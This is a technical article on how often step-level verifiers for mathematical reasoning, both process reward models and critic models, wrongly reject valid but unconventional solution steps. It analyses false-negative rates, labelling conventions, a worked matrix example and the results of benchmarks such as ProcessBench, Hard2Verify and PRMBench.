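# Measuring how often step-level verifiers reject valid but unconventional reasoning

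## Step-level verifiers and the meaning of a false negative

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing out intermediate steps before it gives the answer. A step-level verifier is a model that judges each of these steps as correct or incorrect. Developers use the verdicts to choose among candidate solutions, to guide a search through partial ones, and as a reward signal in training. Checking only the final answer takes less work, but it misses faulty steps in solutions that still reach the correct answer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of model-written solutions in which experts marked the first error. In one olympiad-level subset, 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers contained a faulty step.

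Step-level verifiers accept some invalid steps and reject some valid ones. A rejected valid step is a false negative. False negatives are a particular worry when the step is unconventional, meaning that its technique or route is rare among solutions to the same problem in a stated reference pool. A verifier that rejects such steps discards correct solutions for being unusual, and training on its verdicts discourages a model from writing them.

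### How a verifier reaches a verdict

Written solutions have no fixed boundaries between steps. A common convention is to split them at blank lines. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions had a blank line after every short remark while others ran several deductions into one paragraph, so they had a language model re-insert the breaks and discarded the few solutions whose final answers changed in the process. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, instead trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line. The choice affects any per-step rate. If a paragraph makes three valid claims and the verifier rejects one of them, it has rejected one step out of one if the paragraph counts as a single step, or one out of three if each claim counts separately.

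A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to give each step a numerical score. In the usual form, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write out, the score of step t is

r_t = σ(f(x, s₁, …, s_t))

where x is the problem, s₁ to s_t are the steps so far, f is the network's raw output, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes that output into the range from 0 to 1. Later steps do not enter the formula. This suits the way developers use PRMs, since, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out, a score during generation or search has to come before any continuation exists. For a roundabout method it is a handicap, because the point of an early step may appear only several steps later.

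The verifier accepts a step if its score r_t is at least a chosen threshold τ and rejects it otherwise. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on a subset of grade-school word problems and also used it for the competition problems. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, tuned its threshold on 40 held-out solutions per subject, half of them flawed. One rule in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) applies the threshold to the change in score since the previous step. Under any of these rules, raising τ can only turn acceptances into rejections, so a stricter threshold rejects more valid steps as well as more invalid ones. A false-negative rate therefore means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

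A critic model is a general language model prompted to review a solution step by step and report errors. It takes the whole solution as input, writes comments, and ends with a verdict in the format the prompt specifies. In ProcessBench, the verdict is the number of the first faulty paragraph, or −1 if there is none. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of frontier models' answers to recent olympiad problems, also requires a yes or no on every step. *PRISM* (2026) uses +1, 0 or −1 per step, and accepts a solution only if every step and the final answer get +1.

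Most critics have no τ to adjust, but they differ in strictness. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found that when the model Qwen3-8B rejected correct steps in the cases they examined, its comments treated matters of style as errors. In one case, it faulted a correct area calculation over which dimension in a diagram was which. They also found that altering the model's internal state at the blank line before a comment could make the verdict that followed harsher or more lenient. This is a reason not to assume that a critic's stated objection caused the rejection, although the comments may still play a part.

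### Four outcomes, and a trap in their names

Take "correct" as the positive class. Each verdict then falls into one of four cells.

| | The step is valid | The step is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepts it | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| The verifier rejects it | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Letting each abbreviation stand for a count of steps, the rates are:

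- false-negative rate (FNR) = FN / (TP + FN)
- true-positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN) = 1 − FNR
- false-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)
- true-negative rate (TNR) = TN / (FP + TN) = 1 − FPR

Suppose a test holds 800 valid steps and 200 invalid ones, and the verifier rejects 40 of the valid steps and 140 of the invalid ones. The FNR is 40/800, or 5%, and the FPR is 60/200, or 30%. The share of rejections that are mistaken is 40/180, or about 22%, and it changes with the mix of valid and invalid steps even if the verifier stays the same.

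Pandit and colleagues define TPR and TNR this way, as do Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors in training. Others treat a verifier as an error detector and count a detected error as the positive, which swaps "positive" and "negative" in every term. *BioPRM* (2026), on laboratory protocols, uses error as the positive class. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, label a partial solution "positive" if it contains a mistake. A prompt in *ScalePRM* (2025) defines a false positive as a correct step marked incorrect.

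Swapping the labels can mislead readers badly. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 objected to a step before the first real error in 41.7% of flawed solutions. They call this an "FP" rate, which sounds like leniency, but it measures false rejection. It is not an FNR either, because the denominator counts flawed solutions, not valid steps. The label on a published rate is a poor guide to what it measures, so readers have to check the numerator and denominator.

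### One problem, two routes

If x² − x − 1 = 0, what is x³ − 2x + 1? The usual route takes three steps.

1. The equation gives x² = x + 1.
2. Multiplying by x gives x³ = x² + x = (x + 1) + x = 2x + 1.
3. So x³ − 2x + 1 = (2x + 1) − 2x + 1 = 2.

An unconventional solution uses a matrix M whose eigenvalues are the roots of the equation. (A number λ is an eigenvalue of M if Mv = λv for some nonzero vector v.) The right-hand column lists objections a verifier might plausibly output.

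| Step | Matrix route | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let M be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). | The problem mentions no matrix, and the choice looks arbitrary. |
| 2 | det(λI − M) = λ(λ − 1) − 1 = λ² − λ − 1. | |
| 3 | So the eigenvalues of M are the two roots of the given equation. | The step moves from the unknown x to a property of M. |
| 4 | M² has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). | |
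| 5 | M³ has rows (1, 2) and (2, 3). | |
| 6 | M³ − 2M + I has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), so it equals 2I. | The solution has put a matrix into an expression about numbers. |
| 7 | Let x be either root and v a nonzero vector with Mv = xv. Then (M³ − 2M + I)v = (x³ − 2x + 1)v. | A matrix identity need not carry over to a number. |
| 8 | By step 6 the left side is 2v, so (x³ − 2x + 1)v = 2v. | |
| 9 | Since v is not zero, x³ − 2x + 1 = 2, for both roots. | The step appears to divide by a vector. |

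None of the objections holds. Step 1 is a definition, so it cannot be false. Step 3 uses the standard fact that the eigenvalues of a matrix are the roots of det(λI − M). In step 7, each application of M to v multiplies it by x, so M³v = x³v, and the other terms follow in the same way. Step 9 only requires v to have one nonzero coordinate to compare. All nine steps are valid, so rejecting any of them is a false negative.

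A terser writer might stop at step 6 and add "so the value is 2". The conclusion is true, but the solution no longer shows how the number follows from the matrix, so whether a verifier is wrong to reject the step depends on the labelling convention. A valid step has to follow from the problem and the earlier steps with enough justification, and papers differ on how much is enough. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. Hard2Verify gives no credit to a step that invokes an under-justified result. *LeanPRM* (2026) derives its labels from a formal proof checker and marks the first step that is not justified. It suggests, but does not test, that this convention explains most of its verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench. Some of what looks like false rejection there may be a disagreement about rigour, so an FNR should be reported with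 a written standard of justification.

### Valid, useful, or likely to succeed

A low score on a valid step is a false negative only if somebody reads the score as a verdict on validity, and many PRMs learn to predict something else. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the name PRM for models that judge whether the current step is correct. A model that estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer is, in their terms, a value model. Usage elsewhere is looser, as a footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, for instance, defines the quality of a step as

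q_t = Pr(final answer is correct | x, s₁, …, s_t)

which developers commonly estimate by having a model finish the partial solution several times. A score may also stand for usefulness, or progress. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a reward with a term for how far the latest step improved on the one before, roughly q_t − q_(t−1).

These meanings give different results for step 1 of the matrix route. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small model gets the right answer 95% of the time from the bare problem but only 60% of the time once the solution has introduced M, because it handles matrices poorly. The step is valid, but its progress score is −0.35, and its chance-of-success score of 0.60 falls below a threshold of, say, 0.7. The 0.60 is an accurate forecast of the small model's success, but rejecting the step because of it is a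 false negative. An invalid step can also score well, since a model can recover from it and still reach the right answer.

Labels that people or prompted models assign directly can also obscure the same distinction. Lightman and colleagues had annotators mark steps positive, negative or neutral, where negative covered "unreasonable" as well as incorrect steps and neutral could cover a poor suggestion that was "technically still valid". They left open whether neutral should count as right or wrong at test time, and Zheng and colleagues counted it as right when they trained a PRM on the data. The labelling prompt for *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for many subjects, is stricter and counts a step as bad if it takes significant effort to confirm or leads to a dead end, even if everything in it is true. A PRM trained on such labels may learn to reject the matrix route.

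### From single steps to whole solutions

The same verifier can give verdicts at three levels. A step-level verdict covers each step separately. A first-error verdict identifies the earliest faulty step or reports that there is none. A solution-level verdict accepts the solution only if every step passes.

Benchmarks often use the first-error form because correctness is unclear after a mistake, when a later step may follow validly from a wrong value of x. A fully valid solution doesn't have this problem, but the first-error form can still leave steps unjudged. If a critic names step 3 of the nine-step matrix route as the first error, it has accepted two steps, rejected one, and not judged the other six. The rejection rate is one in nine if those six count as accepted and one in three if they are left out.

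How the prompt asks for errors also changes a verifier's verdicts. Pandit and colleagues compared asking for the first error directly with asking for a verdict on each step and deriving the first error from those verdicts. They scored verifiers by the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR. Under the step-by-step prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.46 to 62.78, while that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.18 to 33.55.

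Small step-level rates grow over a solution. If a verifier rejects each valid step with probability FNR, independently of the others, it rejects a valid solution of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − FNR)ⁿ

At an FNR of 2% per step, the verifier rejects the three-step route 5.9% of the time and the nine-step matrix route 16.6% of the time. It rejects the matrix route nearly three times as often because that route has more steps, even though the FNR for each step is the same. To keep solution-level rejection at 5% over nine steps, the FNR would have to be below 0.6%.

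In published ProcessBench-style evaluations, "TPR" is the share of fully correct solutions in which the verifier accepts every step. Zhang and colleagues report a TPR of about 86% for one PRM on the Omni-MATH subset, where correct solutions average 7.4 steps. If errors were independent and every solution had that average length, an 86% TPR would correspond to an FNR of about 2% per step.

The 16.6% figure assumes, for convenience, that rejections of different steps are independent. With nine steps and an FNR of 2%, the solution-level rate could be as low as 2%, if the rejections all fell on the same few solutions, or as high as 18%, if no solution had more than one. A verifier that rejects the use of a matrix in step 1 may well reject it again in steps 3 and 7, which would bring the rate below 16.6%. Counting rejected solutions directly is therefore safer than calculating their rate from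 the step rate.

An unconventional solution can rank lower because of its length, even when the verifier accepts every step. Lightman and colleagues rank solutions by the product of their step scores. If every step scores 0.98, the usual three-step solution gets 0.94 and the nine-step matrix solution gets 0.83, so the usual solution ranks higher.

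## What existing benchmarks reveal about valid steps that are rejected

Public benchmarks for step-level verifiers mainly test whether a verifier finds errors. They also include valid steps, because otherwise a verifier could score well by flagging everything. The results on those steps give false-negative rates, sometimes after a simple calculation, but these rates describe ordinary solutions much better than unconventional ones.

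Most of the evidence below comes from four benchmarks. ProcessBench and Hard2Verify use unaltered mathematics solutions written by models. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had a model insert errors into correct solutions. LSR-Ben covers science and logic.

| Benchmark | Valid items | Who judged them | What the tables report |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 1,179 fully correct solutions out of 3,400 | Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics | Share of fully correct solutions accepted |
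| Hard2Verify | 1,080 valid steps out of 1,860, in 200 answers | 52 annotators, 35 with a graduate degree | Share of valid steps accepted, and of fully correct answers |
| PRMBench | Unaltered steps in solutions with inserted errors, plus 165 error-free solutions | Mostly inherited labels, with volunteers checking 10% of items | Share of valid steps accepted, plus a separate score for the 165 |
| LSR-Ben | Fully correct solutions, and steps before the first error, in 3,595 solutions | Annotators with bachelor's degrees | A combined score, and the share of flawed solutions flagged too early |

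### Where the valid steps come from

Zheng and colleagues drew ProcessBench's problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (school competition problems), and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Zheng and colleagues rate the benchmark high for "solution diversity" in a comparison with earlier ones, but that rating reflects the number of models that wrote the solutions, and twelve related models can all solve a problem the same way.

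At least three annotators judged each solution. When they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and then a fifth, and kept the solution only if three gave the same verdict. This removed about 30% of the solutions. The annotators had also hesitated when they were unsure how to approach a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions but told them to still check the model's steps one by one.

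Both decisions are sensible for a benchmark of errors, but they may have left fewer unconventional solutions in it. A valid argument that few people recognise seems more likely to split the annotators, and an annotator with the reference solution at hand may mistake a departure from it for an error. Nobody has measured either effect on ProcessBench, though Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discards may have removed particularly hard problems. Even among the correct solutions that were kept, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of those in GSM8K but only 80.1% of those in Omni-MATH.

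Hard2Verify's guidelines are better on this point. Pandit and colleagues told annotators that the reference solution is one valid approach and that others may exist. The benchmark has 80 recent problems from ten competitions, with answers by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Annotators spent an average of 90 minutes on the first grading of each answer, which then went through three rounds of review. They could consult mathematical software and language models, so a language model's bias against unusual steps could in principle have influenced a label.

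Annotators mark a step incorrect if it rests on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic is fine, and they accept "case 2 follows similarly" only after confirming that the argument carries over. The verifiers' prompt is looser: it defines a correct step as one whose content is right and consistent with what came before, and it leaves out the annotators' detailed rules on justification. A verifier that follows the prompt will therefore accept some steps that the annotators failed, which should increase false positives and, if anything, lower the false-negative rate.

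PRMBench's labels are less direct. Song and colleagues took entirely correct solutions from PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' set of human step labels, and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain errors of a specified type. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and found the modification correct in over 92% of them. The remaining steps count as valid, including those after an inserted error, and some of those labels are doubtful. One published item computes a product of cosines in 16 steps and goes wrong at step 8. PRMBench labels steps 8 to 15 as errors and step 16 as valid, although step 16 only concludes that "the mistake didn't change the value of x". GPT-4o, as a verifier, agreed with the other 15 labels but rejected step 16, which counts as a false negative. Under Hard2Verify's rules, the rejection would probably be correct.

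For LSR-Ben, Sun and colleagues had three annotators mark the first error in each solution. When they disagreed, they saw one another's verdicts and reasons and had two rounds to argue or change their minds. The majority decided the label, and about 15% of solutions were dropped in all. Unlike ProcessBench's method of adding annotators, this lets an annotator who understands an unfamiliar argument explain it to the others.

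### Working out a rate from the published tables

ProcessBench ranks verifiers by a score called F1, which differs from the usual F1 of precision and recall. It is the harmonic mean

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names the exact first error, and b is the share of fully correct solutions it accepts. The appendix lists a and b separately. Solution-level rejection is 1 − b.

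The tables have no step-level FNR, but they do give a lower bound on one. A verifier that rejects a correct solution names exactly one step as the first error, so the share of valid steps it names is

(1 − b) / average number of steps

GPT-4o rejected 41.6% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps. It named one step as the first error in each rejected solution, so it marked 4.8% of the valid steps as wrong. The true step-level rate could be higher, because GPT-4o did not judge the steps after the one it named.

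Many later papers report only F1, which leaves a wide range of possible rejection rates. Since a cannot exceed 1, b must be at least F1 / (2 − F1), and it can be as high as 1. Sun and colleagues report average ProcessBench scores of 84.4 for Gemini-3.8-flash and 80.1 for GPT-5.5, both with extended thinking on. These scores are compatible with average rejection rates for correct solutions anywhere from 0% to 27% for Gemini and from 0% to 33% for GPT-5.5.

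*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports both accuracies for several newer PRMs, so its table is more useful here, but some of the older rows contain copying errors. Zheng and colleagues report that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct accepted 94.6% of correct MATH solutions, while the *GPRM* table gives 83.2%. Both list an F1 of 59.4, which only the 94.6% figure produces. Recomputing F1 from the two accuracies is a quick way to catch such errors.

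Hard2Verify's appendix gives a step-level TPR for every verifier, and the FNR is 100% minus that. It also gives a TPR for whole answers, and those percentages are consistent with 42 of the 200 answers being fully correct. The PRM percentages are consistent with smaller totals, about 500 valid steps and 17 or 18 fully correct answers, so they are not strictly comparable with those for critic models.

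PRMBench's appendix lists a "positive accuracy", the share of valid steps accepted, so the FNR is 100% minus that figure. LSR-Ben reports only the early-objection rate described earlier, and converting that rate to an FNR would require the number of valid steps before the first error in each solution.

### How often verifiers reject correct work

The table below gives solution-level rejection rates on ProcessBench as percentages, sorted by the OlympiadBench column. The figures for GPRM-14B, GenPRM-7B and R-PRM-7B-DPO come from Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, and the rest come from Zheng and colleagues. The last column shows how often the verifier located the first error in flawed OlympiadBench solutions.

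| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Errors located, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2.1 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3.1 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 4.7 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 35.7 |
| GPRM-14B | 6.6 | 12.0 | 22.6 | 21.7 | 70.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | 7.3 | 13.4 | 24.2 | 20.3 | 68.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 8.3 | 18.0 | 28.9 | 27.0 | 15.0 |
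| R-PRM-7B-DPO | 8.3 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8 | 23.4 | 41.6 | 34.4 | 45.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 4.7 | 20.7 | 45.4 | 32.0 | 61.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 1.0 | 27.8 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 8.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 17.1 | 30.8 | 68.1 | 58.1 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93.8 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 32.4 |

False rejection is common, and every verifier in the table has a higher rate of it on the olympiad problems than on GSM8K. The increase is largest for RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, from 1.0% to 56.9%. Longer solutions explain very little of this increase. Correct solutions average 5.1 steps in GSM8K and 8.7 in OlympiadBench, so if every step had the same independent chance of being falsely rejected, the rate would have risen only from 1.0% to about 1.7%. Something about the steps themselves must matter. They may use techniques that were rare in the verifier's training data,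 or they may be harder to check. ProcessBench doesn't label techniques, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

Training labels may matter too. Math-Shepherd and the RLHFlow model were trained on estimates of how likely each step was to lead to the right answer, produced by roughly the same method. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K was trained on human judgments of the steps. It rejects far fewer correct olympiad solutions than either and locates more errors, which fits the earlier distinction between a valid step and one that is likely to succeed. But the underlying models also differ, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Zheng and colleagues note that estimated labels depend heavily on the model that generated them and may not carry over to steps that other models write.

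A verifier with a higher F1 can still reject more correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, QwQ-32B-Preview has a higher F1 than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (57.8 versus 54.6) but rejects about six times as many correct solutions. False rejections also increased during the training of R-PRM, a PRM that writes out an analysis before each verdict. After a round of preference training, it located more errors and its average F1 rose from 65.2 to 70.4, but it rejected 32.2% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, up from 22.7%.

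PRMs have trouble with roundabout methods because they don't see the later steps. To address this, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues propose GPRM models, which read the rest of the solution and the verdicts on earlier steps before judging the current one. In their comparison, access to later steps cut the share of cases in which the verifier misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%, and they attribute most of the gain to detours that were no longer penalized. Because the verifier can place the error too early or too late, this drop is not the same as a drop in the FNR.

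The finished GPRM-14B still rejects 22.6% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which judges each step without access to later ones, rejects 12.7%, but it also locates only half as many errors. Access to later steps plausibly helps with steps like the unexplained matrix in the earlier example, though these results do not test that directly.

Hard2Verify's newer critics and harder problems give a different picture, as the step-level rates show.

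| Verifier | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 1.6% | 89.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.6% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 48.5% | 74.5% |

Llama-3.3-70B has the lowest FNR because it accepts almost everything, including nine in ten invalid steps. Pandit and colleagues found that, across the critic models, weaker verifiers miss more errors and reject fewer valid steps. A low FNR is therefore useful only if the verifier also catches errors. A high FNR doesn't necessarily mean that a verifier is good at catching them, since Skywork-PRM-7B rejects almost half the valid steps and still accepts three-quarters of the invalid ones.

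GPT-5's 5.6% corresponds to 61 rejected steps. Only six of the 42 fully correct answers contain any of them, so the rejections either cluster in those six or fall on valid steps within flawed answers. Rejections in flawed answers are harder to interpret because the verifier may have detected the real error but marked a neighbouring step as wrong. Fully correct answers are therefore better for studying false rejection, but Hard2Verify has few of them.

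### How much the settings matter

The same verifier can have very different rejection rates depending on how evaluators run it. The most obvious cause is the choice of threshold. In the ProcessBench evaluation, only the two Skywork PRMs needed a threshold. Zheng and colleagues tried both a threshold tuned on GSM8K and the best threshold for each subset. On OlympiadBench, switching to the subset's best threshold cut Skywork-PRM-1.5B's rejection rate from 74.0% to 52.5%, while the share of errors it located barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.3%. F1 rose by less than four points, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a slight improvement, but the change would matter much more to someone whose correct solutions were being rejected.

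Repeated sampling matters at least as much for critic models. The main ProcessBench results for open critics come from a majority vote over eight outputs. With a single greedily decoded output instead, the share of correct solutions that QwQ-32B-Preview rejected rose from 45.4% to 68.1% on OlympiadBench and from 4.7% to 32.6% on GSM8K. Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct's rejection rate on OlympiadBench rose from 8.0% to 58.4%.

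The voting rule may explain part of this. Outputs that accept a solution all vote −1, while those that reject it can split their votes among different steps. If three outputs accept a solution and the other five each object to a different step, −1 wins even though most outputs rejected the solution.

Some apparent rejections may be malformed or missing answers rather than judgments. With a single output, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct failed to accept 86.7% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 0.9% under voting, and it located none of the errors in the flawed ones. An overly strict critic would have located a few first errors by chance, so unusable answers seem a likelier explanation. A test of false rejection should count them separately.

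The prompt also affects how many correct answers a critic rejects. On Hard2Verify's 42 fully correct answers, GPT-5 rejected six when asked for a verdict on each step and nine when asked only for the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from eight to 20, and the small open model gpt-oss-20B from four to 20. Most of the other critics also rejected more answers when asked only for the first error, though a few rejected fewer. With only 42 answers, each rejection changes the rate by 2.4 percentage points, so the small differences mean little.

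Extended thinking probably also changes the rates. Sun and colleagues switched it off by default, and GPT-5.5's 41.7% rate of objecting too early appears to come from that setting. Switching it on raised GPT-5.5's F1 on LSR-Ben from 50.1 to 58.9. They do not report how often the model objected too early with extended thinking on, so the 41.7% may overstate how often it does so in normal use.

Sun and colleagues concluded from the same results that general language models tend to flag too many errors and PRMs too few, but the evidence that the two groups differ in false rejection is thin. The four language models they analysed flagged an error too early in 28.6% of flawed solutions on average, against 22.7% for the four PRMs. Without GPT-5.5, the language models' average falls to 24.2%. One PRM, Universal-PRM-7B, had a rate of 34.4%, higher than that of any language model except GPT-5.5.

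### Misleading names and redundant steps in PRMBench

PRMBench divides its items into three groups called simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. The last two names have established meanings elsewhere. In logic, a sound argument is valid and has true premises, and a sound proof system proves nothing false. In statistics, sensitivity means the true-positive rate, or 1 − FNR.

Song and colleagues use "soundness" and "sensitivity" as labels for types of test item. The soundness group covers statements that contradict established facts, steps that contradict one another, theorems from the wrong domain, and confidently worded falsehoods. The sensitivity group covers missing conditions, subtly altered statements, and a small set of error-free solutions called multi-solution consistency. Skywork-PRM-7B's sensitivity score of 73.3 is the average of two error-detection scores, 60.9 and 65.8, and its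 score of 93.2 on the error-free solutions, so it does not mean that the model rejects 26.7% of valid steps.

The simplicity group causes a different problem, because some of its "errors" are valid steps. One of its two categories has 758 items averaging two redundant steps each, or roughly 1,500 steps. Song and colleagues say that such steps can be removed without affecting the solution's correctness. In a published example about exchange rates, the two steps labeled as errors only repeat a division and a multiplication to check them. A verifier that accepts those steps is right under the definition of validity used here, but PRMBench counts this as missing an error.

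The labels aren't consistent about detours either. The earlier problem of finding x³ − 2x + 1 when x² − x − 1 = 0 also appears in PRMBench. The original solution finds both roots with the quadratic formula, starts to substitute them, and then abandons them for the usual method. In the altered version, GPT-4o kept the calculation of the roots and inserted an argument that assumes the answer is 2 and then confirms it. The accompanying note correctly identifies the circular argument as an error, but not the calculation of the roots, which the altered solution never uses. Whether an unnecessary detour is labeled an error thus appears to depend on whether GPT-4o added it.

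This matters beyond the benchmark, since developers train verifiers to do well on such tests. Song and colleagues suggest making PRMs better at spotting redundancy by training them on fewer steps with PRM800K's "neutral" label, which often marks redundant steps. They ask verifiers to score validity and redundancy separately, but a PRM that outputs a single number cannot do so. If it learns to give redundant steps low scores, a user who treats the score as a measure of validity will reject valid steps. Unconventional solutions are often longer than standard ones, so this may well affect them. GPT-4o's results on the redundancy items are a warning, because it wrongly flagged 33.5% of the steps that were neither redundant nor wrong.

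PRMBench also reports inconsistent figures for Skywork-PRM-7B. A table comparing accuracy on valid and invalid steps shows the model accepting 30.1% of valid steps, but the detailed results in the appendix show it accepting 88.5%. These figures imply an FNR of 69.9% and 11.5%, respectively.

In the breakdown by category, the PRM accepts about 88% of valid steps in four of the eight categories with errors, and between 25% and 31% in the other four. The overall scores for those other four also differ from those in the paper's main results. This pattern would appear if the threshold changed between two runs and some of the old figures were left in place, but Song and colleagues do not explain it. Neither FNR is safe to quote without rerunning the verifier.

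### The multi-solution subset

Of the solutions in these benchmarks, PRMBench's 165 error-free ones come closest to testing alternative routes. Song and colleagues wanted to test whether a verifier is consistent across different correct solutions to the same problem. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write candidate solutions and filtered out the unreasonable or incorrect ones. The solutions average 14.1 steps, for a total of about 2,300 supposedly valid steps.

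They did not select the solutions for rarity. A second solution from QwQ may follow the standard route in different words, and no label marks the unusual ones. Experts also did not certify each step, as they did for ProcessBench. This matters even when a solution reaches the right answer, since 18.8% of such solutions in ProcessBench's MATH subset contained an error. QwQ is stronger than most of the models that wrote those solutions, so a smaller share of its solutions may contain errors.

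PRMBench's multi-solution scores run from 86.1 to 100, but it is unclear what they measure. The benchmark's usual metric, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for identifying valid steps and one for identifying errors. The published overall scores are consistent with equal weights. Because the multi-solution set contains no errors, a verifier could not earn any points for identifying them, and its PRMScore could not exceed 50. The reported scores must therefore use a different metric, most likely accuracy or the F1 for valid steps alone.

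The two readings give different FNRs. If the score is accuracy, the FNR is 1 minus the score. If it is F1, precision is automatically 1, because every step the verifier accepts really is valid. Then

F1 = 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR), so FNR = 2 × (1 − F1) / (2 − F1)

which is nearly twice as large for high scores.

| Verifier | Published score | FNR if the score is accuracy | FNR if the score is F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
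| MathShepherd-Mistral-7B | 86.1 | 13.9% | 24.4% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 91.1 | 8.9% | 16.3% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93.2 | 6.8% | 12.7% |
| Human volunteers | 96.2 | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| ReasonEval-34B | 97.2 | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 99.2 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 100 | 0% | 0% |

A model can get a perfect score on the multi-solution subset by accepting every step, so a high score there is not evidence of good judgment. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores 100 but catches only 0.7% of the confidently worded falsehoods, 0.8% of the steps with missing conditions and 1.0% of the subtly altered statements. The human volunteers were far better at finding errors, yet they scored lower on this subset than most of the models. o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also have perfect scores, but to save money, Song and colleagues tested them on a proportional sample of 394 items, which would include only about ten multi-solution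 ones.

The subset also seems to be easy. GenPRM-7B, another PRM that writes an analysis before judging, scores 99.2 on it according to Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, which means an FNR of 0.8% or 1.6%. On ProcessBench's MATH subset, it rejects 13.4% of correct solutions. These average 6.0 steps each, so it rejects at least 2.2% of valid steps. PRM800K's problems also come from MATH, so GenPRM-7B rejects a smaller share of valid steps in the supposedly alternative solutions than in ordinary solutions to problems from the same source. Differences in who wrote the solutions and how the evaluators ran the test could account for some of this gap, but it still suggests that the 165 solutions are not full of unfamiliar techniques.

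Newer PRMs have almost no room to improve on this measure, with R-PRM-7B-DPO scoring 99.1 and GPRM-14B scoring 99.5. Yet both reject more than a fifth of the correct solutions in each of ProcessBench's olympiad-level subsets.

### Whether a dedicated benchmark exists

None of these four benchmarks specifically tests how verifiers treat valid but unconventional steps. They do not record the technique behind a step or compare it with other solvers' approaches to the same problem, so their results cannot give a separate FNR for rare methods. PRMBench's extension to physics, chemistry and biology reports no multi-solution results. Sun and colleagues also describe *Socratic-PRMBench*, which sorts reasoning into six patterns, but these do not identify unconventional steps because the same pattern can be common on one problem and rare on another.

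The existing data could still provide a start. Somebody could identify the technique in each of ProcessBench's 1,179 correct solutions and Hard2Verify's 42, then compare it with the techniques in a pool of other solutions to the same problem. Experts have already checked that the steps are valid, which is the part that takes the most work. The search might find few unconventional solutions, because only a few model families wrote the solutions and ProcessBench removed many on which its annotators disagreed.

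## Why good accuracy on standard solutions can hide the rejection of unusual ones

An overall false-negative rate averages over all valid steps, and unconventional steps are usually a small share of them. Suppose a test has 1,000 valid steps, 950 of them standard and 50 unconventional. If the verifier rejects 3% of the standard steps and 40% of the unconventional ones, it rejects 28.5 + 20 = 48.5 steps on average, which is an overall FNR of 4.85%. In general, if w is the unconventional share of the valid steps,

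overall FNR = (1 − w) × FNR on standard steps + w × FNR on unconventional steps

Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR, makes the problem even harder to see because it also depends on how often the verifier rejects invalid steps. In the table, TNR is an assumed 70%, and only the FNR on unconventional steps varies.

| FNR on unconventional steps | Overall FNR | Balanced F1 | Chance of accepting a valid ten-step solution with two unconventional steps |
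|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, the same as for standard steps | 3.00% | 81.3 | 74% |
| 40% | 4.85% | 80.7 | 28% |
| 100% | 7.85% | 79.6 | 0% |

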